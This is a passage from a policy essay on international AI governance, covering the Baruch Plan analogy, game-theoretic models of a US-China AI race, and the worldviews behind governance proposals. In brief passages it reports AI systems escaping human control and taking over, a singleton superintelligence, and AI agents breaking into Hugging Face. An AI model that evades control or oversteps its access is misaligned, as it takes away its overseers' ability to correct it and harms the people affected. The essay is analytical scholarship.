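Judging by the records, neither change would have been enough. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American government had also lost whatever hope it had, and kept negotiating for the propaganda value. They consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it.

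One of those causes would have remained even if the governments had been sincere. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed the locations of Soviet atomic plants, which the Americans could then have bombed. Similarly, an inspector who learns enough about a data centre to confirm what it is doing may also learn how to steal from it or disable it. MAIM therefore conflicts with having an inspection agency, since a government that expects sabotage has good reason to keep inspectors out.

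In the Baruch Plan, the United States asked the Soviet Union to go first, which gave Stalin a respectable reason to refuse. He might have refused a fairer plan too, but the unfair offer made that harder for everyone else to judge. The plan also shows that a government's speech about the survival of mankind is poor evidence of what it is willing to give up. The order of the steps it proposes is better evidence, because it shows who must reveal or surrender what, and who can still withdraw afterwards.

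The same check applies to current proposals. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin 2026) reported in July that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had each published a plan and that they agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether that body would restrain American developers before it examined Chinese ones. "Chips for Peace" raises a similar question, because states outside the group would lose access to chips from the start. Americans are just as suspicious of Chinese proposals. NIPP, an American policy institute, writes that China uses the language of cooperation to build "a structure in which Beijing sets the rules". Either suspicion may be correct, but a country's lead or ambition doesn't prove it without evidence from the proposal's terms.

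Unlike in 1946, when the leading government made the offer, in September 2026 company heads asked the UN for cooperation while President Trump rejected global control, according to ABC News. The nuclear controls that countries eventually adopted were also much weaker than Baruch's proposed authority. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the IAEA's work as "partial measures" and suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible for AI than a single powerful monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from joining them. This precedent suggests that it would be hard to prevent an AI race before it starts.

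### Which remedies survive the differences

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. These conditions are more useful than judging the analogy as a whole, because each difference between AI and nuclear technology weakens some remedies but not others.

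| Difference | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | Frontier AI | Remedy it weakens most |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose use | Mainly weapons, with hopes of cheap power | Useful in many kinds of work | A complete international monopoly |
| Private developers | States funded and controlled it | Companies lead | A shared laboratory like CERN |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A finished model can be copied as a file | Sabotage, or a lasting national lead |
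| Difficulty of detection | Rare, radioactive materials | Chips and software | An inspection agency |
| Disputed risk | Everyone had seen Hiroshima | Experts disagree | Any demanding treaty |

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the strongest case against the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. They prefer to work through existing standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications. Their objection is convincing against putting all AI under one authority, as the 1946 plan would have done with uranium, but weaker against an agency that inspects only the largest projects and leaves hospitals and small firms alone.

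An inspection threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as dangerous systems need less of it. OpenAI's leaders noted in 2023 that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year. Suppose an agency inspects every project that uses more than 100 units of computing power, and a dangerous system needs 400. If that requirement halves each year, the system will need only 50 after three years, and the agency won't inspect it. The agency could lower its threshold, but then it would have to inspect many more harmless projects.

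Private ownership of AI matters less than critics suggest. IAEA inspectors visit reactors that belong to power companies, and the Manhattan Project relied on private firms such as DuPont. Private ownership would be a bigger problem for an AI laboratory like CERN, because companies would have to share research worth billions to them. Such a laboratory would also do nothing to stop a company that declined to join.

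Copying most undermines plans that depend on destroying or withholding a finished system. An attack on a data centre can interrupt a model's training but achieves little once the developer has copies elsewhere. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals must therefore act before training ends. They would also have to agree on when a system had become too dangerous. That is harder if, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't. Restricting chips can still slow the training of new models, but it has no effect on those already released.

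People disagree most about detection. The Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin, of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks a comprehensive ban is practically impossible to verify, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He cites the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. The last two are reasons to doubt that anyone could police every use of AI, but they have little bearing on the training of the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of chips. Baker, another of the scholars Hatz reviews, argues that verification could become as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on those chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

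Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have already taken many advanced chips to China, and that Chinese firms may eventually make their own. Nuclear controls were imperfect too, and Pakistan built its bomb with the help of stolen centrifuge designs. Chinese production would be more serious than smuggling because the United States and its allies could no longer cut off supplies, though China could still agree to let inspectors count the chips it made. An inspection agency could therefore outlast an export ban if China had reasons to cooperate.

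Disagreement about AI's risks makes international controls harder to negotiate, since governments accept intrusive inspections only when they fear something worse. Several scholars in Hatz's review contrast today's disputes with the consensus about nuclear danger after Hiroshima, but the Baruch Plan failed despite that consensus. Even if an AI disaster settled the disagreement, each government might still conclude that it needed AI to defend itself.

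A national Manhattan Project avoids most of these obstacles because it needs neither foreign inspectors nor agreement about the risk. But the lead may not last. The American monopoly on the bomb ended after four years, with a Soviet test in August 1949 that surprised most American planners. One of their war plans had assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. During the war, Zaidi and Dafoe report, people in Washington had joked that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Yet two of the government's senior scientists had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

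## The step from a global problem to a global solution

People who borrow a remedy from nuclear history still have to show that AI needs a worldwide agreement in the first place. Set out in full, their argument runs as follows:

1. AI could do harm that crosses borders.
2. One country's restraint fails if other countries carry on.
3. Governments can reach an agreement to restrain AI, and can enforce it.
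4. Therefore, the world needs such an agreement.

The argument that AI needs a global solution depends on the claim that restraint at home fails without restraint abroad. Speakers tend to leave that claim out, along with any reason to think that governments could enforce a deal. They often go straight from the danger to the conclusion, as James Cleverly did with "AI knows no borders". But one country acting alone can still reduce a danger that crosses borders. A country that vaccinates its own people against influenza, for example, protects many of them whatever its neighbours do. "Pacing the Frontier" was more careful. It stated the claim about restraint openly and admitted that the means of enforcing a deal were missing.

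Even with all three premises, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The speaker also has to assume that no smaller agreement would be enough. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a deal between those two governments might be enough for some years. A global agreement would also have to prevent more harm than it causes, and people who fear a powerful world authority dispute that it would.

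### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to test the claim about restraint. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a state.

| Outcome | Dilemma | Assurance game | Harmony game |
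|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| Only one races | Racer 4, restrainer 0 | Racer 3, restrainer 0 | Racer 1, restrainer 2 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each | 0 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in either case, so both states race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each. An appeal to common humanity makes no difference unless it changes how leaders value the outcomes. If sanctions lower a racing state's payoff by more than 1, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the violators, the penalty has to be more than 2, and somebody has to be strong enough to impose it on a superpower.

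In the assurance game, each state does best by matching the other. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so restraint is better if *p* is above one half. Two governments that both prefer restraint may still race because each doubts the other, so a speech or an inspection that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 can change what they do. A senator who insists that the Chinese will never stop lowers *p* and may help start the race the senator is warning about.

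In the harmony game, a state is better off restraining its developers even if its rival does not, perhaps because its own citizens are the most likely victims of a badly controlled system. Governments in this position need good information about the danger, but not a treaty.

### Which game the AI race resembles

The usual case for the United States racing to build superintelligence treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) object that, under these assumptions, a state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a reason to go to war before that happens. They also point to the danger that the winner loses control of the system, and to the danger to liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name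 for the assurance game.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion by changing the numbers step by step. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They begin with a dilemma in which two racing states get 2 each, and then make three changes:

- They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. For example, AI that can find hidden nuclear submarines might tempt a state to strike first. Haste also undermines safety research, since a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a developer that cannot afford to stop.
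- They cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader may not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres.
- They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and might ease military tension.

With the final numbers, a state should restrain its developers if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. But this result depends heavily on the last change to the numbers. Before that change, mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, so racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that little about the numbers matters beyond their order, but a supporter of racing disputes that order. They also decline to say what a state should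 do if it is certain that its rival will race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when each game applies. Suppose that getting AGI first is worth 100 to a state and getting it second is worth 40. Two states that go at the same pace each have a 50 per cent chance of being first, and a state that accelerates alone raises its chance to 80 per cent. Accelerating therefore adds 30 percentage points to a state's chance of being first. Because being first is worth 60 more than being second, that increase is worth 18. The states are in the prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm to each from a hasty AGI is below 18, and in the assurance game if it is above 18.

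Abraham and colleagues also model a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and states profit from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose the advantage of accelerating exceeds the expected harm by 6 units. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a state will keep a steady pace as long as this earns it about 0.7 units more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the steady pace has to earn it 6 units more. Campaigners who say that time is short therefore make cooperation harder if they convince governments that AGI is near but not that it is dangerous.

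*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, weighs the benefit of winning against the harm of losing control. In its model, a state that builds superintelligence alone has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe with harm *D*, and otherwise gains a benefit *W*. If both states hold back, they gain nothing. Building alone is therefore more attractive than mutual restraint only if (1 − *q*) × *W* is greater than *q* × *D*, that is, if *q* is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once *q* reaches 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and once it reaches 1 per cent if catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

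The formula doesn't include how bad defeat by the rival would be, although this dominates speeches about the race. The harm of defeat does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Suppose *q* is 20 per cent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state should hold back when it is more than 44 per cent confident that its rival will too. If defeat is five times as bad, it needs to be 71 per cent confident. The horrors of a Chinese victory are therefore a good reason to demand inspections, but they don't show that racing is always the better choice.

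The formula also covers people who value the prize very highly. A reader commented beneath the post that leaders might expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. If winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, the dilemma lasts until *q* reaches 50 per cent.

The most detailed model is by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They let one state be ahead of the other and suppose that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts. They measure how bad a catastrophe would be on a scale on which a safe victory is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

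- If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever its rival does.

In a further case, one state is well ahead. It pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because cutting corners is its only chance. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It is the best support in any of these models for the claim that one country's restraint fails, because the careful state's pause gives the careless one a chance to win.

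Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. But in their formulas, a state that "pauses" can still win the race, and the superintelligence it builds is perfectly safe. The result therefore supports slow and careful development better than it supports a prohibition, whose supporters doubt that anyone knows how to build such a system safely. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition, but the paper includes its formulas in full, so readers can check the mathematics themselves.

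They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would move the world towards the assurance game. Their evidence includes opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the new AI safety institutes. They don't mention that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 and called its requirements "onerous". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, treats that decision as typical of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules to gain speed. He argues that this harms the country itself by leaving its people exposed to disinformation, biological weapons and systems that nobody controls, which is close to the harmony game. But Abiri also wants international oversight, and his evidence supports this. If dangerous abilities spread between countries within months, a country's rules protect it from its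 own developers but not from a model released abroad for download.

These works show that the dilemma follows only from particular beliefs about risk and reward, but none measures the payoffs or shows that the United States and China are in an assurance game. The two governments may also rank the outcomes differently. If one put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the other put it at 1 per cent, the more worried government might be willing to match restraint while the other preferred to race regardless. Trust would then be misplaced, and only enforcement or a change of mind by the less worried government would help.

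### The race framing

People who want their country to win the AI race often agree with campaigners about the stakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He and the campaigners both believe that AI could be enormously dangerous and that one country's restraint fails if others continue. They disagree about whether governments can reach and enforce an agreement, which determines whether they ask for a treaty or a faster programme at home. Frightening descriptions of AI therefore do not reliably help the case for cooperation, because a listener who becomes more afraid but no more hopeful about a treaty moves closer to the race framing.

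The language of a race became common in the late 2010s. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China's government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of 62 publications, He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

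CSET's press study, which covers the first part of this history, counted commercial contests along with arms races, so its figures show how common competitive language was, but not how often writers expected war. Over time, a growing share of articles used such language to urge a change of policy or to criticise the idea of a race. Both uses were more common in *Defense One*, which publishes opinion as well as news, than in Reuters. Outside the United States, the institutions that most often used competitive language to urge change were the French and Russian governments, so even before 2020 its use was not limited to the two supposed contestants.

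He and Heeks separate talk of a "race" or "competition" from talk of an "arms race" or "cold war". Companies race one another all the time, and a race can have several runners without harming any of them. A cold war has two hostile camps and justifies exceptional measures, so using the phrase securitises AI before the speaker has given any evidence. The writers they reviewed who accept the phrase do have some evidence for it. The same AI can serve civilian and military purposes, both countries are investing in military AI, and China's armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare".

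Some critics in the review say that the cold-war story exaggerates China's strength, as Americans once exaggerated the Soviet Union's bombers and missiles. One of them counts 61 notable American AI models against 15 Chinese ones. Others say that the story discourages scientists from working together, feeds hostility towards people of Asian descent, and pushes smaller countries to choose a side. Its gravest danger is that each government arms itself because the other does, and so makes the story true. Other critics blame the companies and contractors that profit from the story, though whether they profit is a separate question from whether the threat is real.

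The objection that China is weak is less convincing than it was. Abiri cites a public ranking in which users compare the answers of different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. He argues from this that China is too close for an American lead to last. Critics of the race can't argue both that China is weak and that it is close behind. Abiri's argument has better evidence for chatbots, though a ranking by users is little evidence of military strength.

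Abiri's larger contribution is to set out what supporters of deregulation have to assume: that a lead gained through haste will last, that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that the advantage of being first outweighs the dangers of haste. He makes a strong case against a lasting lead, since China narrowed the gap while the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI. That case would weaken if AI sped up its own development enough to turn a lead of a few months into one of years. His case that rules don't slow innovation is less convincing, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. An exhaust standard can push engineers to design a better car, but a rule that requires three months of tests on a finished AI model delays its release.

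The race framing has nevertheless shaped policy. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race and said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but it did not become law. China's government also relaxed its rules, but less than one would expect if it were simply racing. Its final rules for generative AI, issued in July 2023, dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

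### Smaller solutions

A worldwide agreement has several alternatives besides the race. The simplest is national law. The usual objection is that national law fails because developers elsewhere carry on, but this can mean either that it leaves some danger in place or that it achieves nothing. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a global disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6 per cent. If laws cut the risk from nine of them to 0.1 per cent each and the tenth carries on as before, the total falls to about 1.9 per cent. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the tenth developer, which is a good reason to want it included, but the laws have removed about four fifths of the original risk without it.

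The outsider might become more reckless once its competitors slow down, or their engineers might go to work for it. On these numbers, it would have to become almost nine times as dangerous to cancel out the benefit. Anyone who claims that restraint fails without a global deal should therefore show that the outsider would become that much more dangerous. Such an increase is more plausible under a strict limit on what anyone may build, which gives a defector a chance to get ahead, than under a duty to test models or guard them against theft.

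Some recent American proposals emphasize resilience rather than a treaty or a victory. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, partly by making the systems that AI depends on more resilient and partly by preparing to counter adversaries who use AI for military purposes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) keeps the language of competition but argues that a competitive strategy should have resilience and risk management at its core. An audience that distrusts talk of humanity might accept safety measures on these terms. However, people who expect a superintelligence to escape human control will think both strategies prepare for the wrong disaster, since neither would do much to stop it.

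Groups of states can go further than one country. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI was the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, and the European Union's AI Act can influence companies elsewhere that want to sell in Europe. A group can also supply the penalty missing from the dilemma by refusing to trade with a state that races, or to sell it chips. But a penalty gives a state a reason to restrain its developers only if restraint would end the penalty. American controls on advanced chips may slow Chinese companies down, but they apply however carefully those companies behave, so they don't give China a reason to restrain them.

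Polycentric governance combines these approaches by having many overlapping authorities make rules instead of one central body. The political economist Elinor Ostrom applied the idea to climate change. Some of it already exists for AI in the European law, the Council of Europe's convention, an African Union strategy and a safety network in South-East Asia. Different bodies can handle different dangers, with health authorities watching for engineered diseases and financial regulators dealing with fraud, and if one authority makes a bad rule, others can learn from the mistake. Polycentric governance also avoids the risks of a single world decision-maker, a possibility that Nick Bostrom has explored. However, many small authorities can leave gaps between them, and companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest. The approach suits fraud, bias and most kinds of misuse better than it suits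 a contest between two superpowers, on whom no collection of smaller bodies can enforce rules.

These alternatives do not rule out a worldwide agreement. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds accumulating dangers, such as misuse and proliferation, to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. If danger does build up this way, clubs and national laws could limit the damage while the case for a broader agreement grows stronger.

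### Waiting for everyone else

The claim that only a global agreement will work can become a reason to do nothing at home. Abiri finds that American politicians of both parties are reluctant to impose strict rules unless the country's adversaries make comparable commitments. But governments that fear falling behind avoid making such commitments, so a government can cite the lack of a treaty as its reason not to act alone while also refusing to join one. Abiri says the only firm promise in the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit was to meet again.

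Whether this refusal is reasonable depends on the measure.

| Measure | What a country gains by acting alone | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Rivals and criminals can't easily copy them | Some cost and inconvenience |
| Outside testing and reports of accidents | Its government learns of dangers sooner | Short delays |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | A pathogen is harder to make from domestic supplies | Buyers may order abroad |
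| A ceiling on what AI systems can do | Less danger from its own developers | A rival may overtake it |

Of these measures, only a cap on models' abilities clearly resembles the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game. Protection from theft is worthwhile even for a country that intends to race, since a stolen model wipes out its lead. So "we can't act until China does" may be a fair objection to capping the abilities of American models, but it is a poor objection to having companies report accidents.

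Even a ceiling doesn't require a treaty, because a legislature can pass one that takes effect only when the rival adopts and verifies an equivalent. The country gives up little if the rival never does, and the rival has reason to believe that its own restraint would be matched, which is the belief that cooperation depends on in the assurance game. Politicians who say they would accept limits if others did have no obvious reason to oppose such a law, and their votes on it would be better evidence of sincerity than speeches about global cooperation.

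Action at home also makes an agreement easier to reach. Abraham and colleagues stress that states need ways to verify each other's commitments, because in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Verification depends on powers that only national law can provide. A government can't give a foreign inspector evidence of compliance if it has no right to enter its own companies' data centres and doesn't know which models they are training.

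## The worldviews behind the framings

Legislators who ask experts whether to cap AI models' abilities will get opposite answers from people who have read the same test results. Part of the reason is ideology, in the neutral sense. Most arguments about AI as a global problem draw on one of four worldviews: existential-risk thinking, accelerationism, critical AI scholarship or national sovereignty.

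Oldenburg and Papyshev read one manifesto for each of these framings except sovereignty: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022). They asked what future the writers wanted, whom the writers expected to win and lose, what role they gave science, and how much they thought people could still change.

### The long future and the singleton

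Existential-risk thinkers stress how long humanity's future may be and how easily one generation could lose it. MIRI expects AI more capable than people to pursue its own aims and wipe humanity out, "either directly or as a side-effect" of other things it does. The company or army that built it would gain a brief advantage and then die with everyone else. MIRI doesn't trust the laboratories to take this risk seriously. It wants governments to make decisions about AI together and to be able to halt AI development worldwide.

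People can fear human extinction without being longtermists, and longtermists differ over how much the future should count. William MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He calls influencing the long-term future "a key moral priority", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Someone who agrees with him could still give most of their money to malaria clinics.

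Strong longtermists go further. *Eigenism* (2026), a work of moral philosophy, quotes a 2019 paper in which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people judging an action can often begin by ignoring its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and use them mainly to break ties. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who now attacks the movement, cites an estimate that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people. The 1.3 billion people now living in poverty count for very little beside that figure. *Eigenism* objects that strong longtermism seems to demand that people alive today give up urgent needs to slightly reduce the risk to a speculative population.

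Nick Bostrom's "singleton" is the most extreme answer to the question of who should decide. In a 2006 essay, he used the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to defeat any threat to its own rule. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom hypothesized that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could end arms races, but nobody could correct it if it went wrong.

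MIRI's off switch falls well short of a singleton, because an agency that could halt the training of AI models would not need to control taxes or borders. But it would have to overrule the great powers on AI training, which is enough to alarm people who fear world government. Existential-risk thinkers have a similar fear, since an AI system that overpowered everyone would be a singleton that nobody had chosen.

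### Acceleration as a duty

Andreessen sees history as a long climb out of poverty, driven by technology and markets. "We believe everything good is downstream of growth," he writes. He considers stagnation the danger and blames it on regulators and sceptics, some of whom he dismisses as Luddites or communists. He would leave decisions to entrepreneurs and their customers, because he thinks markets reveal what people need better than any official could. His remedy is to build faster and remove obstacles.

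Andreessen also argues that slowing AI down is immoral. He says AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics, so deaths that a slowdown allows are "a form of murder". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which quotes the passage, treats this as a longtermist obligation, but the victims Andreessen mentions are drivers and patients, not people in the distant future. He is right that delay can kill, since patients die while regulators test a drug that turns out to work. But regulators also save lives by stopping drugs that turn out to be poisonous, and Andreessen counts only the deaths caused by delay. His argument is convincing only if unrestrained AI is unlikely to kill more people than it saves, which is the point in dispute.

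Some accelerationists care less about saving people. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, emerged around 2023, partly to mock the caution of effective altruists. Its supporters wrote on an early website, quoted by Religion News Service, that they "have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Guillaume Verdon, one of its leading figures, uses the vocabulary of existential-risk thinkers to reach the opposite conclusion, that failing to accelerate is the real existential threat.

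*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, observes that longtermism, with its belief in a vast future, moves some people to criticise AI on grounds of existential risk, while others use it to present AGI as something humanity's future requires. The two groups differ mostly in whether they think developers can control what they build.

### Harms that already exist

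Critical AI scholars see AI as a continuation of a long history of inequality and exploitation. They worry about surveillance, badly paid data work and racial bias, and they blame the companies and governments that profit from them. DAIR's researchers want "community needs, not … market demands" to direct science. They involve people from affected communities in a project from the first idea to publication, and believe these people should be paid. They also want communities to be able to refuse a system altogether, even one that works as intended.

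Their objection to the companies' safety work therefore differs from MIRI's. MIRI thinks the companies' efforts are inadequate to the danger. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, objects that companies write their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with communities. A company could satisfy MIRI by proving that its model was under control without addressing this objection.

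Critical scholars also make factual claims about the technology. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that companies present AGI as the next big step with "little proof, beyond speculation" of how large a step it would be. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that AI systems have no intentions of their own and that people set their purposes from outside, so talk of machines that "decide" or "lie" diverts attention from the organisations that deploy them. Rehak also wrote that all existing AI systems were "undoubtedly" specialised for particular domains, which was doubtful for chatbots in 2025 and is a poor description of today's general-purpose models. But the argument about responsibility still holds. OpenAI is responsible for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, whether or not the agents intended anything.

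### Control at home

Governments that put national sovereignty first see dependence on foreign technology as the main danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev find versions of this view in several countries. Russia regulates AI lightly and wants domestic systems to avoid relying on Western platforms. China steers AI through central planning. Brazil treats AI as a precondition for economic progress and partners with businesses to make its industry more competitive. The United States has less reason to fear dependence, so it talks about maintaining its leadership instead.

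In each case the state decides, and the remedy is to build up its own companies, computing power and expertise. This overlaps with the race framing but is broader, because a country can avoid dependence without finishing first. Sovereignty is compatible with international agreements. The Chinese initiative of 2023, for example, calls for global governance on the condition that every state keeps authority over AI on its own territory. But sovereignty does rule out a body like MIRI's off switch that could overrule a government that had not agreed to it.

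In *The Technological Republic*, Alexander Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska tie national sovereignty to each country's share of the world's computing power. An essay in Naked Punch points out that they take full human control over AI for granted. But if MIRI is right, a government could own every chip in its data centres and still lose control of the AI running on them.

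### Three manifestos and the inevitable future

The inevitability that Oldenburg and Papyshev found in all three manifestos takes a different form in each. MIRI expects extinction without an off switch. Andreessen rejects the idea that technology determines history, yet regards free markets as the only way to achieve prosperity. DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless marginalised communities gain power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each group imagines a critical moment when only its own intervention can change the course of events.

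The method made this result likely. People write manifestos to warn that things will go badly unless others adopt their proposals, so a manifesto on an unrelated subject might have passed the same test. A stronger study would include texts from each camp in which the writers discuss several possible futures or compare remedies, as many researchers on existential risk do.

The sample has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They chose the texts for their prominence and describe the result as a snapshot, not a survey of opinion. One of the three camps consists of a single investor. MIRI is at the pessimistic end of existential-risk thinking, so we can infer little from its certainty about people who put the danger at 3 per cent. Oldenburg and Papyshev also read policy documents that seem to share the manifestos' assumptions, such as President Biden's order, which treated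 the amount of computing power used to train a model as a sign of danger. But they did not interview officials, and they say they cannot tell how the ideas reached policymakers.

Oldenburg and Papyshev propose "pragmatic" governance, in which governments would run pilot schemes, record the harm AI does, compensate victims and revise the rules as they learn. Existential-risk thinkers reply that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island, and that most AI failures so far have been small and visible. They concede that the comparison may not hold if a catastrophe would leave no second chance, and they do not settle the matter. Pragmatism is therefore less neutral than it sounds, because it works best if critical scholars or accelerationists are right about how AI will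 fail.

### Whether the rivals are one family

The best-known attempt to explain these worldviews denies that the people who fear AI and the people who want to accelerate it are really opponents. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they say drive the race to build AGI:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
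- Extropianism: an organised transhumanist movement of the 1990s, whose members discussed uploading minds and living on other planets.
- Singularitarianism: AI will soon surpass human intelligence and transform the world, and people should help this happen.
- Cosmism: people should merge with technology and spread through space.
- Rationalism: a community around the web forum LessWrong that tries to reason more accurately.
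- Effective altruism: people should use evidence to do the most good they can.
- Longtermism: improving the far future is a key moral priority.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the three kinds of evidence Torres and Gebru give for this: the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. People who belonged to several of these movements are easy to find. Bostrom was a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and now the best-known advocate of stopping AI, was "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI.

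Believers also paid for much of the start of the AGI race. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel helped fund DeepMind, now part of Google, and Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud. This funding is weaker evidence about what drives the race now, because Amazon and Google have since invested billions in Anthropic, and both could want a financial return without believing in immortality.

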